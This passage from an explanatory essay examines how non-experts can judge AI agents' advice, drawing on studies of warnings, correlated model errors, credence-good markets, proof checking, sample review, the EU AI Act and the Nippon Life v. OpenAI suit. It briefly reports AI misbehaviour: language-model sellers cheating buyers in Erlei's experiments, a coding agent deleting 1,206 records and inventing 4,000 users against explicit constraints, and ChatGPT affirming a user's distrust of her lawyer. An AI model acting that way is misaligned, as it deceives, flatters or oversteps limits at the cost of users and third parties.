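These designs work best for people who can form their own view, as anyone can when they look at a plate of food and suspect the AI is wrong about the rice. In an MIT study of skin disease, which Zewe describes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, doctors already had a diagnosis in mind and used the AI's explanation to test it. Non-experts relied on the explanation to form an opinion, so a plausible error could mislead them. Those who deferred most to the AI also performed worst without it.

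The MIT researchers suggest asking users for a diagnosis before showing them the AI's. That may help people who know a little. But participants in Recchia and colleagues' study gave an estimate first and still did no better than if they had copied GPT-4. If the tenant has to choose a defence first, the choice will be a guess, and if the agent disagrees, the tenant won't be able to tell which of them is wrong.

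Before reading the filing, the tenant could write down when the heating failed, how they reported it and what rent they paid, then compare these notes with what the agent wrote.

### When a warning changes nothing

People who correctly doubt a model's answer may still be unable to find a better one. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study became better at judging when the models were right, but no better at answering the questions. On multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, their doubts were reasonable, since the model was wrong 61% of the time. But their own answers to those questions were right only 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's.

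*Show me the evidence* (2026) found that, in fact-checking, explaining the AI's uncertainty did not change how confident people were in their verdicts. With that explanation, their confidence averaged 5.80 out of 7 when the AI was right and 5.76 when it was wrong. People relied more on their own knowledge only when they knew something about the claim, and they were unfamiliar with 58% of the claims.

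After a warning, the tenant's main options are to search for the answer, ask a professional, or hold back the doubtful part. *JudgmentLens* (2026) reports a survey of 34 lay people who had been through litigation. To understand a court's judgment, 26 said they consulted lawyers or knowledgeable acquaintances, and 23 said they searched online. The survey did not test how well either method worked.

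Whether an option is worth its cost depends on more than the size of the doubt. Let $q$ be the chance that a claim is wrong, $r$ the chance that the action finds and fixes the error, $L$ the loss if the error remains, and $c$ the cost of the action. Acting is worthwhile when

$$q\,r\,L > c$$

Suppose losing the case would cost the tenant $6,000, and a $150 consultation would catch a fatal error 80% of the time. The consultation is then worthwhile if the chance of such an error exceeds about 3%. If the tenant values an evening of their time at $50, and spending it searching the web would catch the error only 5% of the time, the search is worthwhile only if the chance of an error exceeds about 17%.

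The tenant has so much at stake that they should see a lawyer whether the agent puts the chance of error at 10% or 40%. The warning is still useful because it can help the tenant work out what to ask in a short appointment. For the furniture restorer, who might lose $1,070 over the workbench and the van, the decision to pay an accountant at all could depend on how high the chance of error is.

The biology student can hold back most easily, because they can leave a doubtful result out of a report. The tenant may lose by default if they file nothing, but they can drop a doubtful argument that the case does not need, or ask the court for more time.

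### Facts the agent lacks and assumptions it has made

An agent advising a tenant may be uncertain about the world, such as whether a statute overrides a clause in the lease, or about the user, such as whether the tenant complained in writing. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) notes that unclear goals and missing information can lead agents to use the wrong tool or give it the wrong input. A single confidence score does not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, although the tenant may need a lawyer to answer the legal question and can answer the other from memory.

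A score can also leave out an assumption altogether. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the defence works if the tenant complained in writing, and that the defence fails otherwise. If half of the tenants in this position complained in writing, the chance that the defence works is

$$0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.475$$

When an agent displays "95%" as its confidence in the law, the user can't see that it also guessed about the tenant. A list of assumptions, like the one in the Microsoft interface, would show that guess.

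A useful warning would name the doubtful point, explain why it matters and give the tenant something to do. In the invented dispute over unpaid rent, it might read:

> This defence assumes that you complained to the landlord in writing. If you only phoned, do not file it yet. Clause 14 of your lease requires written notice, and I'm not sure whether your state's housing law cancels that clause. Ask a legal aid lawyer whether it does. If you cannot reach one before the deadline on your summons, ask the court clerk how to request more time.

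The tenant can act on every sentence of this warning without knowing any law. But no experiment described here has tested such a warning on people with a real case. It also depends on the agent recognising its own assumption, which agents can't be counted on to do. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models received instructions, some of them ambiguous, about which piece to place. GPT-5 asked for clarification far more often than the others, while the newer GPT-5.5 asked too rarely for the researchers to tell whether it asked at the right moments.

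Warnings also have to be rare, or people may skim them as they do approval prompts.

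## Checks made by experts, software and institutions

The tenant could not judge a lawyer's argument any better than an agent's. People have always depended on experts whose work they could not check, and have found indirect ways to decide whom to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence:

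- the arguments that each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- credentials and ratings from people qualified to judge
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

### Judging an agent as one would judge an expert

A novice who can't follow an argument can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other never does. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise. Quick, smooth replies are much weaker evidence because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can also produce them, and they are almost no evidence when they come from a language model.

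A test score is the nearest thing a model has to a credential. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions without internet access. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. But when the models had to write their own answers, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for agreement with an expert's answer. Omissions also lower that score, so a score below 0.5 doesn't mean that most answers were wrong. Still, only about half of the legal rules the models cited were correct.

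The two tests ranked the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.94). An exam score can therefore help the tenant choose a model, but it is little help in deciding how far to trust that model's answers. Models that kept more closely to the question tended to be less correct, so sounding relevant is not evidence that an answer is correct. Newer models with access to legal sources should do better.

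Outside testing would be a stronger credential, but few agents have it. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) cites an index of 30 leading agents, 23 of which had no third-party testing.

Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI agent earns no fee, but its supplier might, so before following an investment agent's advice, the trader can find out whether the supplier earns commission on the funds the agent recommends.

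Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only an expert can judge today may become obvious later. For example, anyone can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse by looking up on the day. People can test a coding agent the same way by running its program. A tenant facing eviction will learn little from a single court case, because a good answer can lose the case and a bad one can win it. A legal aid office that handles hundreds of evictions a year is in a much better position to keep a track record. A model's record may also describe a version that its developer has since replaced.

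Goldman's own conclusion is mixed, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that judging the experts reliably leads novices to better justified beliefs.

### When several models agree

Goldman's example of worthless agreement is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word. Let $H$ be a claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ mean that a first and a second expert accept it. The second expert's agreement is extra evidence only if

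$$P(Y \mid X, H) > P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)$$

The second expert must be more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

AI models are not as bad as the guru's followers, but they share many errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the rate is

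$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, both accept 8%, so the second model accepts 40% of the false claims that the first accepts. If the models are equally accurate and equally correlated on true claims, the second accepts 85% of the true claims that the first accepts. The second model's agreement then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.85/0.40, or about 2.1, compared with 4 if the errors were independent.

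Choosing a second model from another company may not help much. When Gorbett and colleagues estimated models' judgements from their internal activity, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the pairs from different families accepted nearly as many of the same false claims (8.9% against 9.8%), and a second way of reading the activity slightly reversed the order. The second model's accuracy seems to matter more than who made it. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

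Adding more models has the same problem. In a test of 15 models on Colombian law questions, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, less often than the best single model. Some of the models were weak, but if 15 models with the same average accuracy had made independent errors, their majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time.

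*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts a number on this loss. For $k$ models whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The nine models in the test had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes their votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

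Goldman's condition suggests that a second opinion is better when it comes from a source that reached the conclusion in a different way. A court's self-help guide or a clinic lawyer who has handled similar evictions would qualify. A second model given the text of the statute is probably more independent than one that relies only on its training data.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that requires no expertise. The user asks in separate conversations whether a claim is true and whether its opposite is true. The tenant could ask whether it is true that a phone call counts as notice, and then whether it is true that it does not. If the model answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong, but the check will miss an error that is consistent across both answers.

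### Services that buyers cannot judge

Economists have studied the same difficulty in markets. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term *credence good* for a product or service whose quality the buyer can't judge even after buying it. A driver can tell whether a repaired car runs, but not whether it needed the new part. Sellers can therefore do too little, do more than the buyer needs, or charge for work they didn't do.

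According to the theory set out in a 2006 survey by Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer, either of two rules can make a market work when the seller knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs. *Liability* obliges the seller to solve the buyer's problem. *Verifiability* lets the buyer see what the seller did, so the seller can't charge for anything else.

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) tested the prediction on 936 students. Each buyer had a minor or a major problem but didn't know which. A seller learned which it was, then chose a cheap treatment that fixed only minor problems or an expensive one that fixed both. In the basic version, sellers faced no competition and had no way to build a reputation.

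| Rule | Buyers who traded | Possible gains achieved | Major problems given the cheap treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Impossible |

Liability worked, but verifiability had almost no effect. Reputation had little effect on efficiency, and competition lowered prices but did little to stop sellers from undertreating buyers. Even with liability, sellers who gave the cheap treatment for a minor problem charged the higher price 75% of the time. Average prices also rose.

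An agent's trace resembles verifiability, because it shows the tenant what the agent did but not whether the case needed something else.

Liability is much weaker outside the experiment, where the software prevented sellers from leaving a problem unsolved. A tenant who loses has to suspect that the agent was at fault, then prove it. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, notes that real markets enforce liability imperfectly.

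Erlei ran similar experiments with language models as the sellers. Without liability, the models consistently tried to cheat, and when models were also the buyers, no sale succeeded. Human sellers could also choose a goal for a model selling on their behalf, such as maximising their own profit or everyone's gains. When buyers could see that goal, the market worked well even without liability, but the improvement disappeared when sellers could hide it. Buyers in the experiment could rely on the disclosure, but a regulator may need to verify a company's statement that its agent puts customers first.

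### Proof checkers

In mathematics, software can remove the need to trust a proof's author. A proof checker such as Lean takes a theorem and proof written in a formal language and tests whether every step follows from the rules. It rejects the proof if any step does not, however fluent the argument is.

In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-made disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the researcher Sophie Huiberts (2026) calls it the solution to one of the two big open problems in optimization. The proof-checking software Lean verified the proof, so a person who cannot follow it can still accept that it is correct.

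That person still needs someone to confirm that the formal statement expresses the conjecture. Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which can look right but mean something else. For example, 3 minus 5 equals 0 in Lean if both numbers are declared as natural numbers. An expert has to check the definitions of "polyhedron" and "short path", but this is usually far less work than checking the proof.

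Law and finance have few equivalents because they rarely have a complete set of formal rules to check against. Tax arithmetic comes closest, as Han and colleagues' tax programs showed, but someone must still classify the workbench before the program runs. In the tenant's case, software could confirm that the answer meets the deadline, but whether a phone call was adequate notice may depend on how a judge reads the statute.

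### Reviewing a sample

Where no software can judge the work, experts can review a random sample of it. Suppose that a share $r$ of an agent's outputs is wrong. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen outputs contain no error is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

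The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If an accountant reviews 100 of an agent's tax returns and finds nothing wrong, the error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. It could still be 2%, which would mean 200 wrong returns among 10,000. The accountant would have to review 300 returns without finding an error to lower the limit to 1%. One error among the first 100 would raise the limit to about 4.7%.

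The rule assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who catches a share $d$ of them can claim an upper limit on the error rate of about $3/(dn)$. At the 20.2% detection rate from Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 100 reviews that found no errors would show only that the error rate is below about 15%. Sampling therefore lets experts cover more work but, like Cho and Sun's rule for releasing answers, still depends on experts.

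In a Utah pilot, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit since October 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm from a mistake.

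If the physicians found no error among the first 100 patients, the 3/n rule would put the error rate below 3%, and 500 clean cases would put it below 0.6%. This again assumes that they notice mistakes, which doctors can miss, as shown by the physicians who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output. Weekly samples are useful mainly for detecting change. If a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and a software update raises the error rate to 5%, the chance that the sample includes at least one error is 64% in the first week and 87% within two weeks.

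Under this arrangement, the patient doesn't have to review anything. A legal aid organisation or a tax software company could offer its users the same arrangement.

### Who takes the blame

When nobody has organised such checks, the user is often the only person left to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers.

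Passi and Singh warn that agents put their users in this position. They want builders to make an agent's work easier to inspect, and they want organisations that deploy agents to give overseers time, training and authority. They also recommend that independent reviewers examine failures and have access to the relevant records. These proposals suit a hospital or a bank better than a sole trader, who would have to provide the time and training alone.

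A record of approvals can make the user look more responsible than they were. Huang describes an entrepreneur who had written his constraints in capital letters. His coding agent still deleted 1,206 executive records and invented 4,000 users, through steps that each looked plausible on their own.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, who use such systems professionally, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Huang objects that Article 14 doesn't specify whether people must oversee individual operations or their combined outcome.

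These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. That year the EU agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, the duties will barely apply to ordinary users. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so it leaves out the tenant. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps judges interpret the law, but not AI that helps people write to judges, prepares the furniture restorer's tax return or analyses the student's tomato plants. Where the duties do apply, Article 26 depends on the employer finding a competent overseer, and a lay supervisor lacks that competence.

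### The suit against OpenAI

An American court is considering whether an AI company can be liable for legal help from its chatbot. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, sets out the allegations. A woman had settled a disability claim with the insurer Nippon Life, and her lawyer later told her she could not reopen it. She showed ChatGPT the correspondence and asked whether the lawyer had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT agreed, and she dismissed the lawyer and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case. Nippon counts more than 60 filings across two lawsuits, including one filing with an invented citation.

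Nippon sued OpenAI in March 2026 for interfering with the settlement, abusing the legal process and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and cannot have the knowledge and intent that Nippon's claims require. Nippon replied that it is suing the company, which trained ChatGPT and is responsible for it. The case was still pending as of October.

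Kalish points out that OpenAI promotes ChatGPT as a tool that widens access to justice while describing it as a predictor of words. Both descriptions can be true, but the second gives users little reason to rely on the first. Nippon chose a difficult route by suing under an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals instead of a 1917 law that bans corporations from providing legal services.

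A victory for Nippon would not necessarily help the tenant. Nippon, an insurer, was the user's opponent and wants compensation for having to fight her filings. A tenant who lost a home because of bad advice would be making a different claim.

Two US proposals would make suppliers more liable. A New York bill would ban AI tools from giving legal advice and let people sue chatbot owners who break the ban, according to Strom's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (2026). In Congress, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, people can claim compensation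 for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses such as an extra tax bill.

### Why users should keep some responsibility

Bad filings also harm people who never chose to use an AI. One defence lawyer told Strom that employment suits by people without lawyers cost about 10% to 15% more to defend than ordinary ones. Another described receiving replies to court filings within an hour. One court awarded more than $66,000 in legal fees against a litigant who kept filing invented citations after apologising for them. If only the AI supplier had to pay, such a litigant would have little reason to stop.

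The user may also have information that the supplier lacks. In the Nippon case, the woman's lawyer had already told her that she could not reopen her claim. Court sanctions at least give users a reason to consider such information and look up the citations.

Strict liability for suppliers could also take help away from people who have no alternative. A company that faced a lawsuit every time a tenant lost an eviction case might stop its agent from answering legal questions, or charge more than tenants can pay. The New York bill would ban the advice even when it is good.

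Legal economists often favour placing liability on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. On that principle, the tenant should be liable for an invented decision, because checking whether a decision exists takes minutes, and the supplier of a paid legal agent should be liable for a defence that the agent overlooked. But to win compensation, the tenant would have to show that the missing defence would have changed the result, and would probably need a lawyer to do so.
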